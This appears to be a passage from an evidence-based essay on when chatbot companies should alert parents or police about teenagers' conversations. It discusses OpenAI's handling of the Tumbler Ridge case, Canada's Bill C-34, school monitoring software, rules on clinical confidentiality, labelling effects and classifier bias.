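Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does it, OpenAI tells the parent, and the safety notices stop. This gives teenagers a say, although those with a controlling parent may not dare to unlink. Linking is also voluntary, and Semafor points out that teenagers have little incentive to give their real age and connect a parent's account. Meta has said it will also tell parents when their child discusses self-harm with its chatbot, so the same problem will arise there.

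Families that link accounts are probably the ones that already talk to each other. This makes an alert less likely to reach an abusive parent, but it also means the most isolated teenagers have nobody for OpenAI to alert.

The link between parent and teen accounts ends when ChatGPT identifies the user as 18 or older, and both people are notified. If the age estimate is wrong, a 16-year-old could lose the alerts and other teen protections until someone corrects it. Adults can instead name anyone, such as an aunt or a friend, as a trusted contact, whom OpenAI may notify about a serious concern involving suicide. A 17-year-old can choose only a parent or guardian. OpenAI doesn't notify trusted contacts about violence, so notices about violence end when a young person turns 18.

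### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the teenager's messages over several days described scenarios of gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but didn't contact the authorities.

The user, born on 4 August 2007, was 17 at the time of the ban and within about two months of turning 18. The decision therefore concerned a minor, although much of the later coverage describes an 18-year-old.

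OpenAI's standard for contacting the police was then an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Its staff concluded that the account showed no credible and imminent planning. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research centre, OpenAI also gave the reason that over-enforcement could harm young people, for example if police arrived unannounced at their door.

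On 10 February 2026, the former user, by then 18, shot and killed their mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. CP24 (2026), a Toronto news channel, reports that the shooter then killed a teacher's aide and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at the local secondary school. The shooter died by suicide at the school.

According to the law clinic CIPPIC, OpenAI contacted the RCMP, Canada's national police force, only after the shooting, when the shooter's name had become public. With the name, OpenAI also found that the shooter had used a second ChatGPT account after the ban, which its system for spotting returning users had missed. It reported that account to the police as well.

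Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. Two days later Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary (2026) explained that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because someone may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a chat. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account to the police.

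O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, crisis resources closer to the user's home, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" that it hadn't alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", DW reported.

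According to the letter, work on the new criteria began several months earlier, which would put it before the attack. Yet the company apparently didn't recheck cases it had closed under the old criteria. When a company loosens its criteria, it should reopen the most serious recent cases that the old ones excluded. Rechecking every old flag on a minor would be a poor idea because most go out of date quickly, but only a few cases can have been serious enough for a dozen employees to debate them.

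#### Would a report have prevented it?

Nobody can know whether a report to the police would have prevented the attack, and the evidence points both ways. The police had already visited the family several times over the teenager's mental health, most recently in spring 2025, and had at one point seized guns from the home. They later returned the guns to their lawful owner, about a month before the attack according to a relative quoted in *The Globe and Mail*.

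A report might still have helped, because the police and OpenAI each had information the other lacked. The police knew about the guns and the psychiatric history, and OpenAI knew about days of violent messages. If OpenAI had sent a report in June, it might have been on file when the owner asked for the guns back. A flag that is weak evidence by itself can be much stronger to someone who already has other reasons to worry.

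OpenAI could not alert the parents, because it launched parental controls in September 2025, after the shooter had turned 18. In a similar case now, it would notify a parent only if the parent's account were linked to the teenager's. The notice might allow the parent to lock up guns or call a doctor. But a violent teenager's family can also be in danger, as the shooter's was, so a notice about violence should include advice on the parent's own safety.

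British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that the company's safety team recommended contacting the police and that its leadership, including Altman, overruled the team. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold. The lawsuit may establish which account is right. If the threshold was too high, the remedy is to lower it, but that might not have helped if managers overrode their own specialists.

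Even then, Tumbler Ridge alone can't show where the threshold should be. We know about this account because of what its user did eight months later. The public doesn't know how many other people OpenAI banned in 2025 for similar messages, or how many of them never hurt anyone. OpenAI could count and publish the number of 2025 bans that would lead to a police referral under its present criteria. The case for the looser criteria would be far stronger if there were ten such accounts than if there were 10,000.

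### Canada's response

Eby called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police. The federal government instead put forward *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which had its first reading on 10 June. Its chatbot rules include a duty to interrupt a conversation and direct the user to human help when the user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone.

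The bill wouldn't require companies to report anyone to the police. They would have to publish whatever criteria they use for doing so, along with the number of reports they make and the circumstances. After five years, a review would recommend whether to make reporting compulsory.

The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) quotes British Columbia's attorney general as saying that the online safety bill can't come soon enough, though it falls short of what the province sought. In September she asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026).

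#### Michael Geist's case against a lower threshold

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, has argued against compulsory reporting since the weeks after the attack. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he accepts that in hindsight a report would have done more good than a ban, but he thinks we should judge OpenAI by its process and by whether it followed its own standard.

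Geist mainly worries that if a lower standard made companies report on weak evidence, harmless users could face police investigations. A reporting duty that covers chatbots would also be hard to keep from spreading to emails, text messages and documents in cloud storage, since technology companies handle nearly everything people write.

*Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (Geist, 2026) adds an argument from Canada's legislative history. In 2021 the government proposed monitoring by platforms and rapid reporting to the police, and critics said this would encourage over-reporting and surveillance of lawful speech. The next bill therefore exempted private messages and didn't require companies to search for harmful content, with a narrow exception for child sexual abuse material. Geist thinks a chat with a bot is much closer to a private message than to a public post.

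If a company is penalised for failing to report a dangerous user but not for reporting harmless ones, it will report far too many people.

The comparison with private messages is less convincing. A messaging company passes on what one person writes to another, whereas OpenAI's own system reads the message and answers it. OpenAI already scans conversations, so for its users a reporting duty would mostly change who is told when a conversation is flagged. Geist's objection is stronger for a company that scans very little today, because the duty would push it to scan more.

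Geist wants companies to publish their standards and annual totals, and if the standards prove too strict, he wants the government to help develop uniform ones. In *Everything All At Once*, Geist (2026) is broadly pleased with this part of Bill C-34, noting that the government resisted pressure for compulsory reporting and chose transparency first, though he criticises much of the rest of the bill. The bill still raises privacy questions, and the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on its effects on constitutional rights, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages.

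Transparency is the better first step, but a count of notifications alone would have the same weakness as OpenAI's figure for police referrals. Parliament should also ask how many reports concerned minors and, where the police can say, how many of those led to help, charges or nothing. Five years is a long time to wait for these figures, and the commission the bill creates could collect them every year.

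### What happened when schools monitored students

American schools provide the closest evidence on what such alerts do. Companies such as Gaggle and GoGuardian scan what students write and search for on school accounts and devices, and alert staff to signs of self-harm or violence. Alison O'Daffer and colleagues (2025) examined the websites of 14 such companies. Most monitored students around the clock and used AI to flag them, but fewer than half advertised a human review team.

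Figures from three districts give a sense of the volumes. The Associated Press obtained those for the Kansas and Florida districts, and The 74, an education news site, obtained those for Minneapolis.

| District | Alerts from Gaggle | What is known about them |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | More than 1,200 in ten months | Staff judged almost two thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 about homework |
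| Polk County, Florida | Nearly 500 in four years | 72 led to involuntary psychiatric examination or hospitalisation |
| Minneapolis, Minnesota | More than 1,300 in six months | About three quarters arrived outside school hours |

In Lawrence, about one alert in three was worth a school's attention, though that covers much more than danger. In Polk County, about one in seven led to an involuntary hospital case. That figure doesn't measure how many alerts were right, because a teenager can end up in hospital by mistake, and a correct alert can lead only to a conversation.

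Some false alarms flag real despair that is no longer a sign of danger, the same confusion of past and present that affects Sam's record. A 13-year-old in Minneapolis wrote a class assignment about how a song had helped after a past suicide attempt, and Gaggle flagged it. In Connecticut, police came to a family's home at night and had the parents wake their 17-year-old daughter. The alert concerned a poem she had written years earlier, according to *The New York Times*.

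#### Police contact and outed students

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, surveyed teachers and students in 2022. Of the teachers whose schools used monitoring software, 44% knew of at least one student whom the police had contacted because of it. The share of students contacted is certainly much smaller, since every teacher in a school can know about the same incident.

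A 2023 case from Tennessee shows how badly police contact can go. A 13-year-old girl made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans while chatting with friends who had been teasing her about her complexion. Gaggle's software flagged it, and the police arrested her the same day. According to her family's lawsuit, she was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as a teachable moment. But Tennessee had recently required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police, which removed the step at which an adult could have asked her what she meant.

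Alerts can also reveal things that have nothing to do with danger. In the same 2022 survey, 29% of LGBTQ students said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. This figure has the same weakness as the one for teachers. Reporters from *The Seattle Times* and the Associated Press found more direct evidence in 2025, when the school district in Vancouver, Washington, gave them almost 3,500 student documents flagged by Gaggle without removing students' names. The alerts had potentially exposed at least six of the students to school officials as gay or transgender.

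#### Help delivered

Alerts sometimes identify students whom nobody was worried about. Lynsay Ayer and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, interviewed school staff and others for a 2023 report, and some described students in serious trouble who would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Gaggle has claimed to save hundreds of lives a year. But the RAND team found little evidence on how accurate the software was or whether it reduced suicide, and Gaggle's estimate assumes that the students it counts would have died without its alerts.

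Teenagers tell a chatbot more than they put in a school essay, so a chatbot company has better evidence than a school. But a school is better placed to respond, because a counsellor who gets a false alarm about a poem can talk to the student before anyone calls the police. Dewey Cornell, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, developed a method based on such conversations. In his 2004 field test, school teams examined 188 student threats and resolved about 70% of them as passing remarks, with no lasting intent to harm, often through an explanation or an apology.

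The Minneapolis figures may explain why schools so often lose this advantage. If three quarters of alerts arrive after the counsellor has gone home, the police may be the only people still on duty. Many of the worst chatbot conversations probably happen at night too, so a company planning its notifications should have someone other than a police officer available at two in the morning, such as a crisis counsellor who can contact the teenager directly.

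### How doctors handle confidentiality

Doctors and therapists who treat teenagers usually explain at the start that they will keep what the patient tells them private unless someone is in serious danger. Clinicians call this conditional confidentiality. If there is such a danger, good practice is to tell the teenager before disclosing anything, encourage them to tell a parent themselves, and share only what the person being told needs to know.

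The exception also covers danger to other people. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. That duty concerned an identifiable victim, whereas OpenAI's current criteria allow a referral even if the user hasn't mentioned a target.

Clinicians promise this privacy mainly because they believe teenagers would otherwise stay away, and there is good evidence that many would. Carol Ford and colleagues (1997) played 562 California high school students a recording of a visit to a doctor. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one version and conditional confidentiality in another, and didn't mention it in a third.

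| What the doctor said | Would return for another visit |
|---|---|
| Nothing about confidentiality | 53% |
| Private unless there is serious danger | 62% |
| Completely private | 72% |

Promising confidentiality, with or without exceptions, also raised the share of students willing to talk about sex, drugs or mental health from 39% to 47%. Being honest about the exceptions had a result ten percentage points lower than an absolute promise, but still better than saying nothing about confidentiality. The students were imagining a visit, so they may behave differently in a real one.

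Diane Reddy and colleagues (2002) asked 950 girls under 18 at Planned Parenthood clinics in Wisconsin what they would do if the clinics had to tell their parents that they wanted contraceptives. Of these, 59% said they would stop using some or all of the clinics' sexual health services, or delay tests and treatment for infections. Only 1% said they would stop having sex. This question was also hypothetical, and it concerned routine notification, which is very different from an emergency alert. Still, the results suggest that requiring too much disclosure to parents could discourage minors from seeking help without changing their behaviour.

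No comparable trial exists for chatbots. Teenagers may care less about confidentiality with a chatbot, or they may not realise that anyone could tell their parents. A company could test this fairly cheaply by giving different groups of teenagers with linked accounts different explanations of when it alerts parents, and checking whether they still ask for help. All the explanations would have to be accurate.

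A chatbot company could copy much of what doctors do. It could explain its exceptions to confidentiality when the parent's and teenager's accounts are linked, and again when a conversation becomes serious. Before alerting a parent, it could tell the teenager, "We're worried enough that we're going to let your mum know," and ask whether there is any reason not to. The delay would be short, and the answer could change who should be told. The main risk is that a teenager determined to die might act sooner, so the company should skip this step when the danger is immediate.

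### When the parent is not safe to tell

OpenAI designed its system on the assumption that a linked parent is a good person to tell, which is usually right. Parents can stay with a suicidal teenager, make an appointment and remove dangerous things from the house. David Grossman and colleagues (2005) found that guns were less likely to be involved in young people's suicides and accidental injuries if the household kept them locked and unloaded. If there are guns at home, a notice to a parent may do more good than anything ChatGPT could say, because the parent can unload them and lock them up.

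But some teenagers are in danger because of a parent. In American child protection figures, a parent is responsible in the large majority of confirmed cases of maltreatment. A notice leaves out the conversation, but a violent father may guess what was in it or force the teenager to show him.

Hostile parents can harm a child without being violent. Caitlin Ryan and colleagues (2009) surveyed 224 lesbian, gay and bisexual young adults, and those whose families had strongly rejected them as teenagers were more than eight times as likely to report a suicide attempt as those who had met little or no rejection. The participants were recalling their own adolescence, and the study can't prove that rejection caused the attempts. Still, the findings make it risky to assume that telling a parent about a suicidal teenager will always help.

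#### Adding the parent to the threshold rule

The threshold rule can take account of this. Its illustrative threshold for telling a parent was 20%, which assumed that the parent was safe to tell. Let q be the chance that the parent is unsafe to tell. Suppose that telling an unsafe parent does harm H, whether or not the crisis is real. With B the benefit of a correct alert to a safe parent, C the cost of a false one and p the chance that the crisis is real, the company should send the alert when

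(1 − q) × [p × B − (1 − p) × C] > q × H

If B = 4, C = 1 and H = 4, telling an unsafe parent does as much harm as a correct alert to a safe parent does good, and the rule gives these thresholds.

| Chance that the parent is unsafe | Alert the parent if the crisis is at least this likely to be real |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 5% | 24% |
| 10% | 29% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 50% | Never |

A company needn't investigate every family before it sends an alert, because a small risk that the parent is unsafe hardly changes the decision. But a specific sign of abuse in the conversation changes it completely, so reviewers should look for such signs in every case, including in earlier chats if they have access to them.

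When a teenager's parent isn't safe, OpenAI needs someone else to tell, and this is the weakest part of its arrangement for teens. It could let the teenager name a second trusted adult, such as a grandparent or school counsellor, as adults already can. It could also put the teenager in touch with a crisis line with its own staff and child protection rules. The police remain an option if someone's life is in immediate danger, and in 2025 OpenAI said it was working on how to contact them when it couldn't reach a parent.

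### What should happen to Sam

Suppose Sam's account is linked to Sam's mother, and nothing in the chats suggests that she is unsafe. If the bleak night means a 5% chance of real danger, the chatbot should offer a helpline and ask directly about suicide, but OpenAI should not alert her yet. If Sam says it was a horrible day and explains what happened, nobody needs to tell her. If Sam describes a method and says it will be tonight, the probability of real danger might rise to 60%. OpenAI should then alert her at once, even if there is a 20% chance that she would react badly.

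If Sam had written that the bad night began when a parent hit them, the alert shouldn't go to that household. ChatGPT should help Sam reach a child protection line or another adult, and OpenAI should contact emergency services if Sam seems about to die.

The revenge story needs a separate decision. It is fiction, so OpenAI's July exclusions should keep it from triggering a notice, and the chance that Sam is planning an attack is probably well under 1%. Real classmates' names would raise that chance, but not nearly enough to justify telling the police. If Sam also mentions a date, a way to get a gun and a reason for choosing those classmates, particularly outside the story, that chance might exceed 50%, and OpenAI should call the police without waiting for a complete plan.

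Delay also matters. If OpenAI's reviewers don't read the messages from the bleak night until after a week of ordinary homework chats, the 5% will have fallen, and an alert may no longer describe how Sam is doing. ChatGPT can ask Sam how things are going instead. If the reviewers do decide to tell someone, the notice should give the date of the messages, say whether they were part of a story, and say that nobody has spoken to Sam yet.

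## Whether being flagged harms a young person

Telling Sam's mother about the bleak night could change how she treats Sam for a long time. The labelling effect is harm or changed behaviour caused by being officially identified as a problem. It matters to every decision about flags because it is part of C, the harm done by acting when the danger isn't real. Nobody seems to have measured it for chatbots, but researchers have measured it, or something close to it, in juvenile courts and schools, and the results differ a good deal.

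### How a label can do harm

Labelling theory comes from the sociology of crime. Rowan, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling effects of initial juvenile justice system processing decision*, trace it to Frank Tannenbaum, who wrote in 1938, and to Edwin Lemert, who later distinguished primary deviance, the original act, from secondary deviance, which is what people go on to do partly because others now treat them as deviant.

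A label can change how young people see themselves or how adults treat them, take away something they use, or lead to closer monitoring that finds more to flag. Sam might read a suspension notice and conclude that only dangerous people write such stories. Sam's mother might start searching Sam's room. A ban would end Sam's homework help, and the monitoring system might examine Sam's next story more closely than a classmate's.

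Closer watching differs from the other routes because it can make Sam's record worse without any change in Sam's behaviour. A study that counts only arrests can't distinguish this from a real change in behaviour, but one that also asks young people what they did has a better chance of doing so.

### What juvenile courts did to young offenders

The strongest evidence comes from decisions about whether to take a teenager to court or deal with the offence informally. *Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg, 2010) combined 29 experiments involving 7,304 young people, with an average age of 14 to 15. Researchers or officials assigned some of them at random, or nearly so, to formal processing by the juvenile justice system. The others went to a programme such as family counselling or were released.

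The table gives the difference in how many offended again, as an effect size. Negative numbers mean that formal processing increased offending. The last column converts each effect into a percentage, assuming that 40% of the teenagers who avoided formal processing offended again.

| Comparison | Effect size | Formally processed teenagers who would offend again |
|---|---|---|
| All trials, first follow-up | −0.11 | 45% |
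| All trials, longest follow-up | −0.15 | 47% |
| Against simple release | −0.04 | 42% |
| Against a programme with services | −0.16 | 47% |
| Trials where most teenagers had earlier offences | −0.29 | 53% |
| Trials of first-time offenders | +0.31 | 28% |

Formal processing didn't reduce offending overall and probably increased it slightly. Only the results for the longest follow-up and for teenagers with earlier offences are clearly different from zero. The result for first-time offenders suggests a decrease, but it comes from only three trials and could easily be due to chance.

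It is less clear that labelling caused the increase. If it had, the difference should be largest between teenagers who were formally processed and those who were simply released, because release labels a teenager least. That difference was close to zero. The difference was larger when the comparison group got counselling or similar help, so much of the apparent harm may come from formally processed teenagers missing out on that help. The comparison with released teenagers can't rule out a labelling effect, though, because most of them had already had contact with the police, which may also label a teenager.

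There are also reasons to be cautious about these trials. Twelve of the 29 came from one group at Michigan State University, which had developed its own diversion programme, and those trials had an average effect of −0.20, compared with −0.03 for the rest. Most of the 29 date from before 1990, and the few later ones found no clear effect in either direction.

A newer study, *Crossroads in juvenile justice* (Cauffman, Beardslee and colleagues, 2020), followed boys for much longer. It recruited 1,216 boys aged 13 to 17 in California, Louisiana and Pennsylvania just after their first arrest. The study covered offences, such as theft and minor assault, for which officials had sent roughly half of first-time offenders to court. Boys processed formally went before a judge and usually spent 6 to 12 months under supervision. The others typically had 1 to 6 months of probation, with conditions such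 as an apology letter or community service.

| Within five years of the first arrest | Formally processed | Informally processed |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 60% | 43% |
| Incarcerated at least once | 28% | 17% |
| Completed high school or equivalent | 71% | 78% |

Officials didn't make these decisions at random. For example, they were more likely to choose court for boys who had spent longer in detention after the arrest or had a lower opinion of the police. Cauffman and colleagues weighted the data so that the two groups matched on 33 background measures, but an official may have noticed something about a boy that those measures missed.

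The boys who went to court reported more violence, more delinquent friends and lower expectations of future opportunities than the other group. But the two groups reported about the same amount of offending overall, and similar levels of anxiety and depression. They differed much more in arrests than in total reported offending, which suggests that closer monitoring explains part of the difference in arrests.

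*Labeling Effects of First Juvenile Arrests* (Liberman, Kirk and Kim, 2014) matched 43 young people in Chicago who had been arrested for the first time with 126 similar ones who hadn't been arrested. Arrest made both later offending and later arrests more likely, but the effect on arrests was much larger and mostly separate from the effect on offending. This suggests that closer scrutiny led to some of the later arrests, though the sample is small and the result depends on how well the matching worked. Petrosino and colleagues doubted that scrutiny was the whole explanation, because formally processed teenagers in five trials also admitted to more offences, but that difference was too uncertain to settle the matter.

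Labels can also change who a teenager's friends are. Rowan and colleagues, who used data from the same boys as Cauffman, found that over three years the boys who went to court made more new friends who broke the law, and fewer who didn't, than the other boys. They were no more likely to drop existing friends. The effect on new friendships depends on other teenagers finding out about the label, or on the labelled boy expecting them to.

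The effects of labelling may not last. *Does it Take a School?*, a conference paper that compared matched groups of arrested and non-arrested South Korean teenagers, reports more violent delinquency among the arrested in the first two years but not in the third. Arrest did not damage their education, which the researchers think may be because South Korean schools are more tolerant. So the harm of a label seems to depend partly on what schools and families do next.

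### Mental health labels and help-seeking

A flag for self-harm is closer to a diagnosis than to an arrest, and a diagnosis can help a young person get care. According to *Stigma as a barrier to early intervention*, young people in Ontario said a mental health label could validate what they were going through and get them into services, but could also add to the stigma. Going without a label could hurt them too, because services could turn away someone they judged not sick enough.

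*Effects of diagnostic labels on perceptions of marginal cases of mental ill-health* (Altmann, Fleischer and colleagues, 2024) tested how a diagnosis changes people's opinions of the person who has it. Participants read short descriptions of people with mild symptoms who might or might not have a disorder, and half were told that the person had a diagnosis. In the first experiment, with 261 American adults, readers who saw the diagnosis rated their empathy at 3.43 out of 5, compared with 3.15 among the other readers. They were also more convinced that the person needed treatment, and rated the problem as more likely to last (3.11 against 2.74). Most of these differences came from the description of bipolar disorder, so they may not apply to every label. A second experiment, with 684 people and three other disorders, also suggested that labels make recovery seem less likely.

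A teenager's suicidal thoughts can change within hours, so it is a mistake to encourage the belief that the problem will last. If Sam's mother received an alert that called Sam "suicidal", she might be kinder and call a doctor sooner, but she might also be more likely to treat one bleak night as a permanent condition.

Labels also don't always lead the people who most need help to seek it. *Testing the diagnostic expansion hypothesis with a population-based survey* asked Australians what they would do if they were the person in a short description. When the person was currently well but had a personal or family history of depression, respondents who called the description "depression" were more likely to say they would seek professional help. When the person had major depression, with or without suicidal thoughts, respondents who used the label were not clearly more likely to say so. The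 survey measured only intentions, and people who use the word readily may differ from others in many ways.

*I Was Embarrassed to Go and See a Counsellor*, a review of interview studies, reports that a diagnosis brought some young people relief and insight. But a 24-year-old remembered thinking, "Okay, I'm one of those people now", and a 22-year-old said the diagnosis "made me feel like I am the problem". In the same review, young people with depression described similar stigma whether or not they had a formal diagnosis, so some of the harm attributed to labels may come from the illness or from other people's reactions to it.

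### When identification is harmless or helpful

Many adults worry that asking teenagers about suicide might give them the idea. *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs*, a 2005 paper by the psychologist Madelyn Gould and colleagues, tested this in a randomised trial ("iatrogenic" means caused by the treatment itself). Gould's team surveyed 2,342 students at six New York high schools and randomly chose which classes were asked about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Two days later, all the students took a second survey that included those questions.

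Students who had seen the suicide questions in the first survey were no more distressed than the others, either straight afterwards or two days later. About 4.7% of them reported suicidal thoughts since the first survey, compared with 3.9% of those who hadn't seen the questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among students with signs of depression, the figures were 18.9% and 23.8%, so the questions may even have been a relief to them. *Asking preadolescents about suicide* tested the same concern in 194 children aged 8 to 12, who were screened repeatedly over a year, and found no sign that the questions increased suicidal thoughts.

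These are good reasons for ChatGPT to ask Sam about suicide directly. They are weaker evidence about flags, because a flag singles someone out and Gould asked whole classes.

An Australian trial with 1,802 students at 22 secondary schools comes closer to testing this. At ten schools, students answered questions about anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts, and a school counsellor met anyone with severe symptoms or suicidal thoughts within 48 hours. At the other twelve, students answered fewer questions and received only a list of services. *Potential mental health-related harms associated with the universal screening* (Braund, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reports that twelve weeks later, students who had the fuller screening were no worse off on anxiety, depression, distress or stigma. They were also less likely to say they had needed support but not sought it.

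The trial suggests that identifying struggling students can be harmless, and perhaps useful, when a trained person follows up quickly. But both groups went through some screening, so the trial can't show that screening itself does no harm. The results are also averages over all students, most of whom never met a counsellor. If meeting a counsellor had badly embarrassed a few students, the averages might barely have changed.

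Younger children may be more sensitive. *The impact of universal mental health screening on stigma in primary schools* (Songco, Francis and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 798 children aged 8 to 13 in six schools. The study varied how often the children answered questions about their symptoms, and whether they did so before or after questions about stigma. Children who answered the symptom questions first initially reported more stigma. Over 12 weeks, however, shame about themselves and the wish to keep problems secret decreased among children who answered symptom questions more often and increased among the others. Six schools are too few to be confident about these results, but the changes suggest that a single unexplained check could be worse than regular ones that children come to see as normal.

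### What carries over to a chatbot

Rowan and colleagues use the sociologist Harold Garfinkel's idea of degradation ceremonies to explain why a court appearance might label someone so effectively. In a successful ceremony, someone with the authority to speak for the community presents an act as out of the ordinary and not accidental, and sets the person apart from everyone else. A court hearing does all of this in front of witnesses, but a risk score that nobody sees does almost none of it. How far the court evidence applies to flagging therefore depends mostly on who learns of the flag.

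| What the company does | Who learns of it | What follows | Most likely route to harm | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores a message | Nobody | Perhaps stricter scoring later | Closer watching | Chicago arrests, loosely |
| Gives a more careful reply | The teenager, if they notice | Less detail, a helpline or a question | Slight change in self-image | Trial of suicide questions |
| Has staff review the chat | A few employees | A decision and a record | Later reviewers expect the worst | Experiments with diagnostic labels |
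| Suspends or bans the account | The teenager, and sometimes a parent | Lost access, perhaps an appeal | Self-image and lost access | None that fits well |
| Alerts a parent | Parent and teenager | A talk, a doctor or a punishment | Changed treatment at home | School screening with a counsellor |
| Tells the police | Police, probably parents, perhaps the school | A visit or an investigation | All four | Arrests and juvenile courts |

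The court studies apply fairly well to a police referral, although the referred teenager may never have broken a law. They apply poorly to everything above it in the table. The boys in Cauffman's study had a public hearing and months of supervision. A teenager who gets a helpline number has neither, so those studies are not good evidence that a helpline stigmatises teenagers.

A ban has no good parallel because it is a punishment by a private company, often for something that isn't an offence. A teenager can usually open another chatbot within a minute, so losing access is less serious for most users. But a teenager who relied on ChatGPT for company may feel rejected by the only listener they thought wouldn't judge them.

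Many teenagers seem to expect that an AI won't form an opinion of them. *What Parents Can See* (2026), which compares posts by parents and teenagers, reports that teenagers on Reddit find talking to an AI less embarrassing for this reason. A risk classifier does something close to forming an opinion, and a teenager who learns this from a visible flag could be put off confiding again, in a chatbot or in anyone else.

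*Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) quotes experts who thought constant monitoring by parents could also make young people less open. One argued that no young person would willingly use a platform that logged every conversation for parents, and another warned that automatic alerts could damage trust. Parents in the same study wanted more alerts, including for sex, drugs and bullying. Both groups were giving opinions rather than reporting measured effects.

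The closest thing to direct evidence is what users have written about age restrictions. In the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected, one user said they left a platform after it put them in a restricted mode and asked to scan their face, because they feared being identified. Others accepted limits on sexual content but objected to also losing the comfort and creative writing. These users were reacting to a rule about age, though, and a flag about their own conduct might feel more personal.

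No published study appears to have measured what happens to teenagers after a chatbot company flags them, compared with similar teenagers it didn't flag. Nobody outside the companies knows whether flagged teenagers write less about their problems, move to a less careful chatbot, or feel looked after. A company could start to find out by surveying teenagers a few weeks after an unneeded helpline message, a suspension or a parent alert.

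#### How closer watching creates a pattern

Closer watching after a flag could lead to more flags even if the teenager never learns of the score and behaves no differently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a harmless teenager has a 1% chance of a false flag in an ordinary month, and that after one flag the company scores the account more strictly, which raises the chance to 10%. Over the next year, a teenager under ordinary scoring has about an 11% chance of at least one false flag, compared with 72% for a teenager under stricter scoring. The second teenager's log probably shows repeated flags, although the two behaved identically.

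Companies already make some use of a user's history. OpenAI's safety summaries carry earlier concerns into later chats, and the Youth AI Safety Institute suspected that parent alerts depend on an account's accumulated history. Companies shouldn't ignore this history, because it can reveal real danger. But repeated flags are good evidence of a pattern only if the later ones would have happened without the first. A reviewer should therefore be able to see whether Sam's second flag came from ordinary scoring or from a stricter setting triggered by the revenge story.

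### Whose messages get flagged by mistake

Labelling does more harm if the same groups are repeatedly mislabelled. In Cauffman's study, 53% of Black and Hispanic boys were arrested again within five years, compared with 36% of White boys, although the three groups reported similar amounts of offending and violence. Boys may not all answer such questions the same way, but a gap in arrests this large is probably partly due to where police look for crime.

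Text classifiers can have a similar bias. Maarten Sap and colleagues (2019) found that software trained on common hate speech datasets was up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the training data. Raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers drew their attention to its dialect.

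Ben Hutchinson and colleagues (2020) found that a model for detecting toxic language rated sentences as more toxic when they mentioned some disabilities. They also found that texts about mental illness mention gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction unusually often, so software trained on such texts may link them. A teenager who mentions a psychiatric diagnosis in a story about a shooting could plausibly get a higher risk score than one who leaves the diagnosis out. Thiago Dias Oliva and colleagues (2021) compared tweets by drag queens and white nationalists, and found that a Google toxicity model rated many of the drag queens as more toxic than the white nationalists, apparently because their tweets contained words that the community uses affectionately.

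All these studies tested older software that detected offensive language rather than danger, mostly in adults' public posts. A modern language model handles context better, so its errors may be smaller or different. Chatbot companies don't publish false positive rates by dialect, disability or sexuality, so it would be unwise to assume the gaps have closed.

If 10% of teenagers write in a way that doubles their chance of a false flag, they receive about 18% of all false flags. Mistakes can also harm them more. School monitoring has already exposed gay and transgender students to staff, and an alert to a hostile parent could do the same at home. Under the threshold rule, a company should want stronger evidence before it alerts that parent, but it often won't know which teenagers are at risk. It shouldn't try to work out who is gay to protect them. It would do better to test the classifier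 on writing from volunteers who have said which groups they belong to, and to have people who know the dialect label the training data.

### Describing, explaining and appealing

A company can reduce stigma by recording what a teenager did instead of what kind of person they are. Altmann and colleagues cite research in which noun labels for social categories made those categories seem more stable, so a reviewer who reads "violent user" may expect more violence than one who reads a dated description of Sam's story. Alerts to parents can do the same. Some parents in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* wanted a summary of what a chat was about and what had triggered the flag, so they could ask the right questions. A full summary would reveal too much of what the teenager said in confidence, but a sentence about the conduct would answer some of those questions.

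Explaining the action helps too. Shagun Jhaver and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed. More than a third did not understand why their posts were removed, and those who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal fair. In a separate analysis of 32 million Reddit posts, they found that users who received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed. Most of these users were probably adults, and moderators may have explained themselves more often to users who seemed reasonable, but adding an explanation takes very little effort.

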